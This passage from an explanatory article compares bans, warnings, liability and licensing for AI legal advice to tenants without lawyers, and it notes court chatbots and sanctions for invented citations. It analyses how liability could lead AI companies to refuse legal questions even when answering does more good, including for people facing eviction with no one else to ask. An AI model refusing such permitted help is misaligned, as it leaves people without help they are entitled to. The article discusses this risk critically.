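| Approach | Tenant who would get the right answer | Tenant who would get the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on tailored advice | Loses the answer and may pay rent she doesn't owe | Avoids the bad advice |
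| Mandatory warnings | Gets the answer, but may hesitate to use it | Probably still follows it |
| Liability for bad advice | Gets the answer, unless the company refuses such questions | May get compensation later |
| Supervised licensing | Gets the answer if a licensed service covers her problem | Less likely to get the bad advice, and has someone to claim against |

A ban harms people without lawyers the most, because they can't turn to a solicitor instead. The injunction Nippon wants could have this effect in Illinois if the court counts every tailored answer as the practice of law. A ban might also be hard to enforce against models that people run on their own computers.

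Warnings don't restrict access and cost almost nothing, but the experiments with general disclaimers give little reason to expect much protection. A law could instead require warnings about specific consequences, such as eviction for unpaid rent. The tenant who was about to stop paying would then learn that she could be evicted, even if the rest of the answer was wrong.

Making AI companies liable would change who pays for mistakes, which at present is usually the user. Pierga cites a Missouri appeal court that penalised a self-represented litigant $10,000 over invented cases, and a federal court in Michigan that fined another $2,900. In January 2026, however, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit declined to sanction a self-represented man it suspected of citing invented cases, but reminded litigants that "accuracy and honesty matter".

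The cost of liability could be small if companies spread it over all their users. If one answer in 1,000 led to a £2,000 payment, the cost would be £2 an answer, which most people could afford more easily than a solicitor. But the company would pay for wrong answers without receiving any of the £7,200 that a correct one can save the renter, so it might refuse to answer even when answering would do more good than harm on average. It would have the most reason to refuse when a mistake could lead to someone losing their home, even if that person had nobody else to ask.

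Liability also works poorly for modest losses. A tenant who couldn't afford a lawyer for her original problem may not be able to afford one to sue an AI company. If she did sue, she would have to prove that the chatbot's answer, not her own decision, caused the loss.

Supervised licensing lets a company offer legal help under conditions set by a regulator. England already regulates automated firms this way. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes a similar approach in medicine, where some US states permit AI-supported prescribing in trial programmes with defined human oversight. Licensing protects people more than a warning does and keeps more help available than a ban. But a licensed service has to recover the cost of supervision, and each type of problem needs its own service, so a person with an unusual dispute may find none that covers it.

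Courts can provide some of this help free of charge. The federal court for the Northern District of New York has a virtual assistant that guides people through its procedures, and Alaska's court system has worked with the company LawDroid on a chatbot for people without lawyers. Alaska also trains court staff to accept that people use AI and to direct those people to reliable sources. Courts have little money to spare for these measures. The measures would work alongside general chatbots, because a person who gets only procedural information from the court can still ask ChatGPT whether to sue.
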